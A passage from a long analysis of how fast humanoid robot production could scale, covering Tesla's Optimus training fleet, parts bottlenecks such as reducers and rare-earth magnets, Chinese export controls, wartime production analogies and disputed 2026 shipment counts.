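Tesla plans to get around this by building the first fleet for itself. On an earnings call in October 2026, Elon Musk said the company needed 10,000 to 20,000 of its Optimus humanoids to practise a wide range of tasks in an "Optimus Academy" and so provide training data (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). Earlier that year, Tesla North's *Elon Musk* (2026) reported a plan for at least 10,000 real robots, and perhaps 30,000, alongside millions of simulated ones.

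Tesla will first train its Optimus robots on data from people, then have them practise in simulation and in the real world, according to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026). Stanciuc mentions a *Business Insider* report that trainers at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, wore helmets with cameras to record tasks for Optimus. The academy also depends on a production line that has only just started.

If 10,000 robots each practised for 16 hours a day, they would collect about 58 million hours a year. How long that takes to produce enough data depends on the target:

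| Robots practising | Hours collected per year | Time to collect 500,000 hours, as for GEN-1 | Time to collect 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 584,000 | 10 months | 1,500 years |
| 10,000 | 58 million | 3 days | 15 years |
| 1 million | 5.8 billion | Half an hour | 2 months |

Tesla's fleet could therefore match the size of Generalist's dataset in its first week, using data from the robot's own body. If robots need only a hundredth of Goldberg's 100,000 years, the fleet could collect that in about two months. If they need all of it, a fleet of 10,000 would be far too slow, but a million robots would be enough.

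These are best-case figures, because they assume every hour is useful and no robot breaks. Resetting the scene could also take a lot of labour. Suppose each robot attempts a task every two minutes, and a person needs ten seconds to tidy up after each attempt (both numbers are invented). The fleet would make 4.8 million attempts a day, and tidying up would take nearly 1,700 people working eight-hour shifts. Robots could do some of this themselves, for example by unpacking a box they had just packed, but they couldn't repair breakages such as a smashed glass. And 10,000 robots in one academy would encounter less variety than 10,000 robots in different homes and factories.

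The plan is also expensive. Todd gives a figure of $100,000 per humanoid, so 10,000 of them would cost $1 billion before Tesla had sold any. 易 reports that Musk expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027.

Goldberg suggests starting with robots that do one narrow job well, selling them, and collecting data while they work. Engineers can make such a robot reliable by combining learned models with conventional software for geometry, physics and motion planning, so it doesn't need an enormous dataset first. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, which takes this approach with machines that sort packages. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps out. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years' worth of data, which Ambi has used to improve them and teach them to stack packages. Waymo has done something similar with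 driving.

But sorting packages teaches a robot little about cooking or plumbing, and 22 years is a tiny part of 100,000. To close the gap this way, companies would have to keep finding new jobs that their robots can nearly do already. A fleet that started at 10,000 robots and doubled every year would collect Goldberg's 100,000 years in four years instead of 15, if companies could build 80,000 robots and find work for them by the fourth year.

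## How fast factories and parts suppliers could raise output

Fleets of that size depend on factories and parts suppliers. Denain and Rivière estimated how fast both could grow by looking at how quickly robot production is rising and how quickly the output of other complicated goods grew when demand suddenly jumped. They also worked out how long new factories take to build and which parts would run out first.

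### Robot output in 2025

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | Just under 3 years |

Humanoid output is growing fastest, but Denain and Rivière trust that trend least. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work, so today's sales are a poor guide to how many a warehouse or factory would order. But makers have barely started to invest in automated production lines, so they could raise output further if humanoids become useful.

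If all these trends continued, the world of 2031 would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million four-legged robots, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. (These totals fit the doubling times only if they count every robot made by then, not the output of a single year.)

Four-legged robots are a better guide to how fast output can grow when a machine is useful. Production rose from a few thousand a year to 81,000 as customers bought them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers, led by Unitree with about 40% of the market, undercut Boston Dynamics' prices by more than 90%.

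Robot arms have been in production for longer, and their output has grown unevenly. It was approaching the hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s, then levelled off until the 2010s, when it rose quickly as Chinese manufacturing expanded. Factories worldwide now use 5 million industrial robots, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). That is about nine years of output at the 2025 rate.

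### Building and staffing the factories

The production line in a robot factory takes more work than the building. Engineers have to install precision machines, check that they perform to specification, develop the assembly process and train the workers. In Shanghai, Tesla went from breaking ground to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière consider this one of the better comparisons, because assembling a car is mechanically closer to assembling a humanoid than most factory work is. With unlimited money, they think a new robot factory in China would take six to nine months, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries it would take at least two years.

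Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months, instead of building new factories. Ford switched a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. That plant still made vehicles afterwards, so converting a plant to make humanoids might take longer. In China, where new factories are built quickly, converting an old one saves little time.

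To estimate how much factory space the world would need, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a humanoid factory run by the US company Agility Robotics. It covers 70,000 square feet and makes 150 to 500 robots a year, with a target of 10,000. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. Car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot per year.

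At that density, 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's plant in Texas. Each would take about 2,000 people to build, or 40,000 in all. Running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 workers, judging by battery and car factories. Most of the jobs don't need advanced skills, so companies could train people while the factories go up.

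The staffing figure looks low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and the same number of workers per square foot would mean about 790,000 for 10 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's plans imply more workers than a car plant would need, but they expect savings at larger scale. The floor space estimate also relies on a production target far above RoboFab's current output. At 500 robots a year, the top of its current range, making 10 million would take 1.4 billion square feet. Some of that gap probably reflects a lack of orders, not space, but nobody will know how much until a humanoid factory runs at full rate.

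The world's car factories could also make far fewer robots if output is estimated by floor space rather than weight. Todd used weight and estimated nearly a billion robots a year. At 0.1 cars per square foot, the factories that make 90 million cars a year cover about 900 million square feet, which is enough space to make roughly 80 million humanoids a year. Both estimates assume the factories stop making cars, which people would still want, as one reader of Todd's estimate pointed out.

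### Which parts run out first

Denain and Rivière calculate how many robots the supply of each part would allow by dividing the number of that part made worldwide each year by the number in one robot. Because a factory can't finish a robot that is missing a part, the part with the lowest result limits how many robots can be built in a year.

Most parts are nowhere near a limit. The world makes about 7 billion cameras, 31 billion miniature motion and pressure sensors and tens of billions of bearings a year. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras. The scarcer parts are mostly in the joints:

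| Part | Humanoids per year that current supply allows | Four-legged robots per year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | No limit given |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution joint-angle sensors | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | No limit given |
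| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | No limit given |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

Reducers, a type of gearbox, rank lowest. Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues (2026) describe three types in *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain*, a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3. In a planetary reducer, a central gear drives several smaller gears that circle it inside a toothed ring. Spreading the load over many teeth lets it deliver a lot of force, but it has some slack. A cycloidal reducer rolls a disc off-centre and withstands shocks well. A strain wave reducer bends a thin, flexible gear against a rigid one. It is light, compact and almost free of slack, but the flexible gear weakens over time under heavy loads.

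The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation has 6 planetary reducers for joints that carry weight, such as the thighs, and 4 cycloidal ones for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year. Either supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the number made in 2025. The world also makes about 12 million strain wave reducers a year, so the ceiling of a million humanoids implies 12 in each robot.

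Designers could get around a shortage of one type of reducer by using another, since all three are proven and their uses overlap. But even if any reducer could go in any joint, the ceiling would rise only to about 770,000 robots a year, because the three types add up to 17 million reducers a year and each robot needs 22.

The real limits are lower than the table suggests, because each figure assumes that one kind of robot gets the world's entire supply. Factory machinery and robot arms need reducers too, and humanoids compete with four-legged robots for them. The ceiling of 750,000 four-legged robots implies four planetary reducers in each. On the trends Denain and Rivière project, makers would produce about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 four-legged robots a year by the end of 2027. Those robots would use 3.2 million planetary reducers a year, more than the world makes now. Suppliers therefore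 have to expand to keep up with current trends, even without a jump in demand.

The supply of strain wave reducers may also be smaller than 12 million. A broker's note summarised in CFi.CN's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026) puts the 2026 capacity of Harmonic Drive, the leading Japanese maker, at 3.47 million. The total is just under 6 million with the Chinese makers Leaderdrive and Laifual, including capacity Leaderdrive is still building. Unless other companies make the rest, strain wave reducers would also limit output to around 500,000 humanoids.

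Estimates of how fast factories and parts suppliers could raise output are imprecise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot parts, because makers have no standard parts list and good supply data don't exist. Denain and Rivière think their supply figures for motors, screws and sensors are probably too low, because little information is public.

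If reducers stopped limiting output, torque sensors, joint-angle sensors and screws would be the next limits. Some humanoids use planetary roller screws in their legs to turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Bezold and colleagues warn that some critical joint parts have never been in industrial-scale production, and that screw makers can't expand without more high-precision grinding machines. Leaderdrive, which is moving into roller screws, still discards about one in five of those it makes, according to CFi.CN's *人形机器人量产加速 绿的谐波龙头优势全面爆发* (2026).

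### Hands change the calculation

The parts list describes a cheap or mid-priced humanoid without very dexterous hands. Tesla, by contrast, is moving toward more dexterous hands. Denain and Rivière count about 50 actuators (motors with their gearing) in each hand of its current Optimus. They estimate that if enough of the industry did the same, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

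If a humanoid needed 36 strain wave reducers instead of 12, a supply of 12 million a year would be enough for only about 330,000 robots. Finger reducers are also much smaller than those in an elbow or hip, so existing factories may not be able to make enough of them.

Hands are the most expensive part of a humanoid. Bezold and colleagues found that the best five-fingered hands, which have about 24 independent movements, easily cost more than $70,000 at today's small production volumes. Cheaper ones usually wear out too soon for industrial work.

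Denain and Rivière doubt that this will slow growth much. The jobs likely to drive demand first, in warehouses and light manufacturing, don't need a fully humanlike hand. Better software also often makes up for simple hardware, as Physical Intelligence showed with its plain grippers.

That argument is reasonable for the first few hundred thousand robots. It fits less well with the boom they consider next, which starts when robots can do most manual tasks. If many of those tasks need fingers, the robots that set off the boom will use far more reducers than the parts list includes.

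### How fast reducer supply could grow

Reducers are hard to make well, but much easier than computer chips. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres, not nanometres, and don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers accept lower profits than their Japanese rivals and invest aggressively. They are also in the same industrial clusters as their customers, so they can change and test designs quickly.

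Denain and Rivière expect output to reach at least twice its current level by 2028 and four times by 2030, in line with suppliers' existing plans. That would be enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand jumped, they think output could plausibly grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

Recent sales suggest how hard that would be. Leaderdrive sold 425,000 strain wave reducers in 2025, up 72.5% in a year, CFi.CN reports. Most of that growth came from using existing machines more, as the company used 68% of its capacity, up from about 43% the year before. If it sold roughly what it made, its capacity grew only about 9%, from around 570,000 reducers a year to 625,000. Once its existing machines are fully used, it will have to build more capacity to keep growing, and it is now adding enough for another million reducers a year.

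Other suppliers are growing quickly too. Laifual (2026) reported an 80% rise in revenue for the first half of 2026. The Shanghai company EYOU, which makes complete joints with the motor and reducer built in, sold 95,000 in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026, according to *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). A Unitree G1 has 29 joints, so a million is enough for about 34,000 such robots.

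The market as a whole is growing more slowly. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) gives an industry estimate that Chinese sales of strain wave reducers will rise 26%, from 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 to 4.8 billion in 2026, though the number sold could rise faster if prices fall. There is less evidence about planetary reducers, which are among the scarcest. Liao's *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (2026) reports that the manufacturer Apex Dynamics called them a key source of growth when it announced a double-digit rise in profit for early 2026.

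If reducer output has doubled by the time demand jumps, it would have to grow by about 70% a year to reach 10 times today's level three years later. To reach 30 times today's level, it would have to multiply by about 2.5 each year. Even the lower target would require the whole industry to match Leaderdrive's 2025 sales growth for three years in a row by adding machines.

New ways of making reducers could help raise output. The German supplier Schaeffler plans to start large-scale production of strain wave gearboxes for humanoids in 2027, according to humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*. Schaeffler presses the metal for its gears into shape instead of cutting it away. Japanese makers are more cautious about expanding. They may lose sales as a result, but their caution is understandable because most humanoids still go to laboratories and trade shows.

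### Magnets and Chinese export controls

Magnets could also limit the supply of motors, though Denain and Rivière's report doesn't discuss them. Bezold and colleagues explain that most humanoid joints use permanent-magnet motors because these produce a lot of force for their size. The strongest magnets contain rare-earth metals, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

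Since April 2025, exporters in China have needed a licence for each sale of seven rare earths. These include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. Robots need heat-resistant magnets because heat builds up in the joints of two-legged humanoids, as Bezold and colleagues found in their own tests.

In October 2025 China announced much wider export controls, covering five more rare earths, some processing equipment, some battery materials and certain goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. It suspended them for a year after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027. The extension covers just six of the 2025 notices, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends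 a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026), and the April licences remain in force.

On 30 November, China also announced export controls on some legged robots, which take effect on 29 December. A legged robot needs a licence if it has any one of the features listed in the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026). These include a weight of 80 kilograms with the battery, a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour, a range of 15 kilometres and the ability to climb 30 centimetres. Robots with wheels on their legs have higher limits for speed, range and climbing.

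Two-legged robots are exempt unless they can join together into a machine that the rules cover. A joint needs a licence only if its maker designed it for a robot that the rules cover and it exceeds limits on force, including 200 newton-metres of torque. A Chinese company can therefore ship a complete humanoid without a licence under these rules.

Stan (2026), in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*, points out that the rules on software and know-how, however, apply to every kind of legged robot, including humanoids. They cover simulators, systems for collecting data and training models, and the technology behind arms, dexterous hands and flexible joints. A Chinese maker that wanted to open a humanoid factory abroad might need a licence to send its own designs there.

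The ministry says the robots have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that it will approve export applications that meet the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The effect of the controls will depend on how quickly the ministry approves those applications.

For now, these controls affect where companies can make robots more than how many the world can make. Unlike a factory in China, one in Ohio or Bavaria has to wait for an export licence before it can buy Chinese magnets, and it also takes at least a year longer to build. If China refused licences outright, other countries would have to expand their own refining before they could make large numbers of motors.

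### What sudden demand did in the past

Wars have repeatedly forced manufacturers to expand quickly. Denain and Rivière collected six cases and compared how fast yearly output grew before and after demand jumped. The last column shows what such growth would mean for robots, applying each case's growth rate after the jump for three years to a starting output of 200,000 humanoids a year.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | 200,000 humanoids would become |
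|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 4.4 million |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 17.9 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 million |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 20.1 million |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 460,000 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 980,000 |

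Denain and Rivière instead divide the growth rate after the jump by the rate before it for each case. The result is between 1.4 and 2.2 in the cases they consider most comparable, which exclude rubber (4.65) and drones (about 1.2). They then multiply the current growth rate of each kind of robot by this range. Four-legged robots would double every 5 to 8 months, and arms, wheeled robots and drones every 10 to 16 months.

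The humanoid forecast first assumes that growth in output slows to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, or about 2.5-fold a year. A jump in demand would then raise growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. After three years, makers would be producing about 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

This method is weak because it assumes that a boost works as well on fast growth as on slow growth. Fighter plane output went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, but that doesn't show that an industry already growing 2.5-fold could reach 5.5-fold. None of the six industries reached 5.5-fold. If humanoids matched the growth rates these industries did reach, the result would be anywhere between half a million and 20 million. US tanks had the closest starting point, with output already growing 2.57-fold a year, and their growth rate gives nearly 18 million, though they are only one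 case.

The wartime cases could also overstate how fast robot output can grow. Governments could redirect whole industries and switch car factories to making tanks, while robot makers would have to outbid other buyers for factories, engineers and parts. Tanks and shells also had settled designs, whereas Bezold and colleagues found no standard design for humanoids. A supplier that builds a production line for one joint may therefore find that next year's robots need a different joint.

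There are also reasons to expect faster growth. A robot that could replace a manual worker at a fraction of the cost might be worth far more than anything in the table, so companies would have more money to spend and more reason to solve each shortage quickly. Demand for robots would also probably last, whereas wartime production collapsed as soon as the orders stopped. Suppliers would therefore be less hesitant to buy machines that take years to pay for themselves.

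Synthetic rubber is probably the best comparison for parts that hardly anybody makes yet, such as roller screws. Its growth rate is the highest in the table partly because it started from almost nothing. Building the industry took four years, even with huge sums of government money.

Drone production suggests that some robots can be built in large numbers without waiting for new factories. Production of the small drones used in Ukraine, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, began in workshops and passed 2 million a year. A workshop can assemble a frame, four motors and a camera. A humanoid would be harder to build there because it needs 22 precision reducers.

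### If demand jumped at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière combine all this in their scenario of a jump in demand at the end of 2027. Money is then no longer a constraint, but companies spend much of 2028 building factories, and the shortage of parts only starts to ease after about a year. That leaves roughly two years of rapid growth. They estimate these yearly rates of production for the end of 2030:

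| Type of robot | Achievable | Plausible | Very hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | More than 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

They call the lowest humanoid range "clearly achievable". Making more than 15 million humanoids a year would require unusual luck with reducer gearboxes and probably robots with simple hands. Four-legged robots start from a larger production base and need fewer small reducers. Drone output can grow before new factories open, and propellers, the likeliest shortage, are much easier to make than gearboxes.

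The plausible range for humanoids is lower than the 10 to 30 million from the historical cases because it accounts for the wait for factories and reducers. It still requires very fast growth after that wait. If output keeps doubling every nine months during 2028, it would rise from 200,000 to about 500,000 a year. Output would then have to grow about 3.2-fold a year to reach 5 million by the end of 2030. Reaching 10 million would require 4.5-fold annual growth, the pace of US tank production, and reaching 15 million would require 5.5-fold, faster than in any of the six industries.

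By the same calculation, reaching 3 million would take only 2.4-fold growth, slightly less than the growth assumed before demand jumps. The "clearly achievable" range therefore depends on humanoid output continuing to double about every nine months, and hardly at all on a jump in demand. That trend comes from a few years of sales to laboratories and marketing departments.

Most of the growth before 2030 would probably happen in China. A new Western factory ordered at the end of 2027 would be unlikely to open before 2030, although converted car plants could start production in the second half of 2028. Chinese factories could open within a year, and they would be near most of the suppliers and wouldn't need export licences for their magnets.

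These figures are also annual production rates, and the number of robots at work would be smaller. If output climbed to between 5 and 10 million a year along this path, makers would have built only about 4 to 7 million humanoids in the three years after demand jumped, compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

All these estimates assume that people run the expansion, without superintelligent AI and with little help from robots. Even if robots helped more, the wait for the first new factories would be the hardest part to shorten, because few capable robots would exist yet.

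## What robot production in 2026 shows

Denain and Rivière expected makers to produce about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Shipments in 2026 were on track to reach that rate, but most of the robots went to people who wanted them for research, stage performances or data collection.

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research company, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). That is about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half. AgiBot of Shanghai remained the largest maker, but its share fell from 43% to 28.8%, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Its third-quarter share amounts to about 4,600 robots, slightly fewer than its quarterly average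 in the first half, so all the growth came from other makers.

At the third-quarter pace, makers would ship 64,000 humanoids a year. That pace would have to double about every ten months to reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, which is slightly slower growth than Denain and Rivière assumed.

Some professional forecasters had expected less. Morgan Stanley at first predicted sales of around 28,000 humanoid robots in China for 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. It then raised its forecast to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). The research firm IDC has also raised its forecast for 2030, to more than 750,000 worldwide, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). Reaching that number from about 55,000 in 2026 would require nearly doubling every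 year. IDC's forecast is still only half of the lowest figure Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable by 2030, though they assume a jump in demand.

Prices give an early test of Todd's cost curve, in which a robot gets 20% cheaper with every doubling of production. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports IDC's finding that the average price fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. Shipments grew more than fivefold that year, or about 2.4 doublings, so the price fell by roughly 9% per doubling. One year of prices is weak evidence about costs, because the average also changes when buyers switch between small and large robots.

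### Why the counts disagree

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots manufacturers shipped. GDN Online reports a count for the first half of 2026 from the California firm Smart Analytics Global, and two Chinese industry bodies reported much higher counts. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) covers the count from the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) covers the count from a national industry group headed by Zhang Feng.

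| Who counted | Shipped, January to June 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 worldwide | 9,700 | Over 7,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 |
| The Alliance | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers | Not given | Not given |
| Zhang's group | Over 40,000 from China | Not given | Not given |

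One reason counts differ is that some cover robots built, while others cover robots shipped or sold. Unitree's listing prospectus, which 廖 cites, shows that in 2025 the company built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. Some customers had not formally accepted their robots by the end of the year. But the largest figure is less than 10% above the smallest, so the choice of what to count can't explain why one count is twice another.

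Researchers also have to estimate what companies don't publish. According to TechNode (2026), the research firm Omdia estimated in January that Unitree's 2025 shipments were 4,200. That is about a quarter below the figure in the prospectus.

The definition of a humanoid probably matters more. IDC (2026) includes robots with a humanlike upper body on wheels, and names them among its fastest-growing categories. Counterpoint Research seems to include them too, since it ranks Galbot as the third-largest maker and Galbot launched a wheeled two-armed robot in January, but Counterpoint's release doesn't list the models it counts. Excluding AgiBot and Unitree, IDC found about 11,000 robots, while the other two research firms each found about 5,000, so IDC may be counting more of the smaller companies or more kinds of robot.

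Zhang's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. If AgiBot and Unitree shipped about 15,000 of the 40,000, other Chinese makers shipped 25,000, around five times what Counterpoint Research found. 廖 notes that the group did not disclose how it counted. An earlier Chinese report put the country's shipments for all of 2025 at about 14,400 but did not explain its method either, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

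*PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China expects to build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Whether it meets that target will depend partly on which count is used. By the count from Zhang Feng's group, makers would need to build another 60,000 in the second half of the year. By Counterpoint's worldwide count, they would need more than 60,000 in the last quarter alone, nearly four times as many as in the third.

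### Who buys humanoids

The research firms agree more about where the robots go. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half went to buyers who use them for entertainment and performance or for research and "data production", which means recording training data for robots. About another 19% went into service jobs such as greeting and guiding visitors, 13% into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses and logistics.

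IDC sorts shipments differently and gets a similar result. Koetsier reports that labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres took about 69% of them, down from 83.8% a year earlier.

According to TechNode (2026), Smart Analytics Global classed more than 70% of shipments as industrial or commercial. This seems to conflict with the earlier figures unless "commercial" includes entertainment. A company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* explains that renting has become a common way to supply robots for live shows and automated shops.

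The best-selling models suit these buyers. AgiBot's X2 is widely rented for performances in China, and Unitree's G1 sells mainly for research and education. AgiBot has also placed groups of G2 robots on production lines for electronics and car parts. Galbot's robots work in automated pharmacies, where they also collect training data.

Consumers are a newer market. On 1 October, the Chinese company PrimeBOT began delivering two models of personal robot for homes, shops and classrooms. Both start at 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), a tenth of the average price of a humanoid. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects commercial services to adopt robots faster than households or industry.

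Manufacturing and logistics took 18% of shipments in the first half, or about 4,000 robots. The share rises to 37% if service jobs also count as productive work. Even 4,000 probably overstates the number doing productive work, because many of these robots are on trial. The founder of UBTECH, a Chinese maker that specialises in factory humanoids, says those in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans", according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. At that rate, all 4,000 working ordinary shifts would do the work of 2,000 people. By comparison, China made 556,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025.

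The mix of uses is changing, though, with theme parks, shops and public venues accounting for most of the growth in the third quarter. Greeting visitors requires much less dexterity than assembling a phone, so this growth is little evidence of whether robots are getting better with their hands.

### Tesla's production line

Tesla planned from the start to make humanoids for industrial work, but it has missed several targets. In January 2025, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year. A year later, as Electrek reported, he admitted that no Optimus robots were doing useful work in Tesla's factories. Longport describes a different plan, for 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, and says Musk gave up the 2025 target mainly because of problems with the robot's hand. By Omdia's count, Tesla shipped at most a few hundred robots in 2025.

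Tesla removed the production lines for its Model S and Model X cars at its factory in Fremont, California, to make room for Optimus. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, Tesla said construction for Optimus had begun and that production should start later in the year.

In its third-quarter report, published on 21 October, Tesla announced that the first production-quality Optimus robots had come off the line. The company said it would keep changing the hardware and the manufacturing process, but that the process was already good enough for a commercial product. The report gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue, and left the entry for production capacity blank, as 易 points out.

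On the earnings call the same day, Musk said Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line that can make a million robots a year, and that reaching that rate would take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). A million a year is about 20,000 a week, more than the whole industry shipped in the third quarter by Counterpoint's count. It is also twice what the world's current supply of planetary reducers would allow, based on Denain and Rivière's parts list. A second line, in Texas, should start around the summer of 2027, and Tesla wants it to eventually make 10 million a year.

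Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk expects to deliver the first Optimus robots to other companies around the end of 2027, and that he told investors not to expect large sales that year. These robots would start with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock.

Three problems remain. The first is the hand, which a Tesla engineer named on the call as one of the hardest parts of the hardware. Its fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and unlike human skin they don't heal. 易 reports that most of the other mechanical and electrical design is becoming stable.

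The second is wear. Musk said Tesla has to make sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month, and the engineer said the reliability of the custom gears was still a concern.

The third is the AI, whose design Musk said still needed work. Tesla plans to fit a more powerful chip, the AI5, around April 2027, and to train the robots in the practice fleet described earlier. Musk also promised to release, within a month or two, a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance.

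Lambert thinks XPeng and Boston Dynamics are at least as far along as Tesla and face the same problems. Given Tesla's record, its deliveries to outside customers are unlikely to start before the end of 2027 and will probably start later.

### Why a ramp is slow when the building exists

Tesla had the building, the money and long experience of mass production, but still expects to need at least a year. In a January 2026 post quoted by Fortune (2026), Musk explained that the more new parts and steps a product has, the more slowly its production ramps up. Almost everything in Optimus is new, so he expected production to be "agonizingly slow" at first and very fast later.

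An electric car was easier in this respect because Tesla could buy wheels, mirrors and glass from companies that already made them. Musk said on an earlier call, transcribed by AllMind, that Optimus has no such supply chain, so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself.

Optimus has about 10,000 parts. Suppose each part has a 99.99% chance of being present and usable when the line needs it (an invented figure), and that problems with different parts are unrelated. The chance that all 10,000 are ready is then 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so nearly two in three robots would be delayed by at least one part. If each part had a 99.999% chance of being ready, the chance for all of them would be about 90%. Factories keep spare stock to cover late deliveries, but they can't stockpile a part that its supplier has only just learned to make.

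Output therefore follows the slowest part. When engineers fix that part, output rises until the next slowest one limits it. Early on, each fix gains little because many other parts are nearly as slow. Once most of the slow parts are fixed, output can climb quickly until it approaches the rate the line was built for. This produces the S-shaped curve that Musk described.

When the design changes, some parts have to be developed again. If Tesla alters a finger, it may need new moulds and gears, a supplier has to learn to make them, and someone has to test how long the new finger lasts. Tesla is keeping the first robots for its own practice fleet, so at least it won't have to replace their hands at customers' sites.

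Short-lived hands would also limit how many robots can work at once. If a factory made 10,000 pairs of hands a month (again an invented figure) and each pair lasted one month, it could keep at most 10,000 robots working, because at that point every new pair would replace a worn one. If each pair lasted three years, the same factory could support 360,000 robots. Making hands last longer can therefore increase the fleet as much as building more factories.

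Some makers have increased production much faster than Tesla, though from a low starting point. The US company Figure, which shipped a few hundred robots at most in 2025 by Omdia's count, has reported going from one robot a day to one an hour. At that rate, a line would make 8,760 robots a year if it never stopped, or about 2,000 if it ran a single eight-hour shift on weekdays. Tesla's target of 20,000 a week is about 120 an hour, day and night.

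Zhang reports that PrimeBOT announced its 5,000th robot on 25 October and its 10,000th on 8 November, doubling its cumulative output in 14 days. That is about 357 robots a day, twice the whole industry's rate of humanoid shipments in the third quarter by Counterpoint's count. At that rate, PrimeBOT would make about 130,000 robots in a year.

But cumulative output doubles easily when it starts near zero. A factory that makes the same number every day doubles its total between day 14 and day 28. PrimeBOT may also have been assembling stockpiled parts, and it announced how many robots it had made, not how many it had sold. Its robots cost a tenth as much as the average humanoid and don't have to survive factory shifts. Its output shows that makers can already build simple humanoids in large numbers, but not that they could do the same with a robot like Optimus.

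### Output or usefulness

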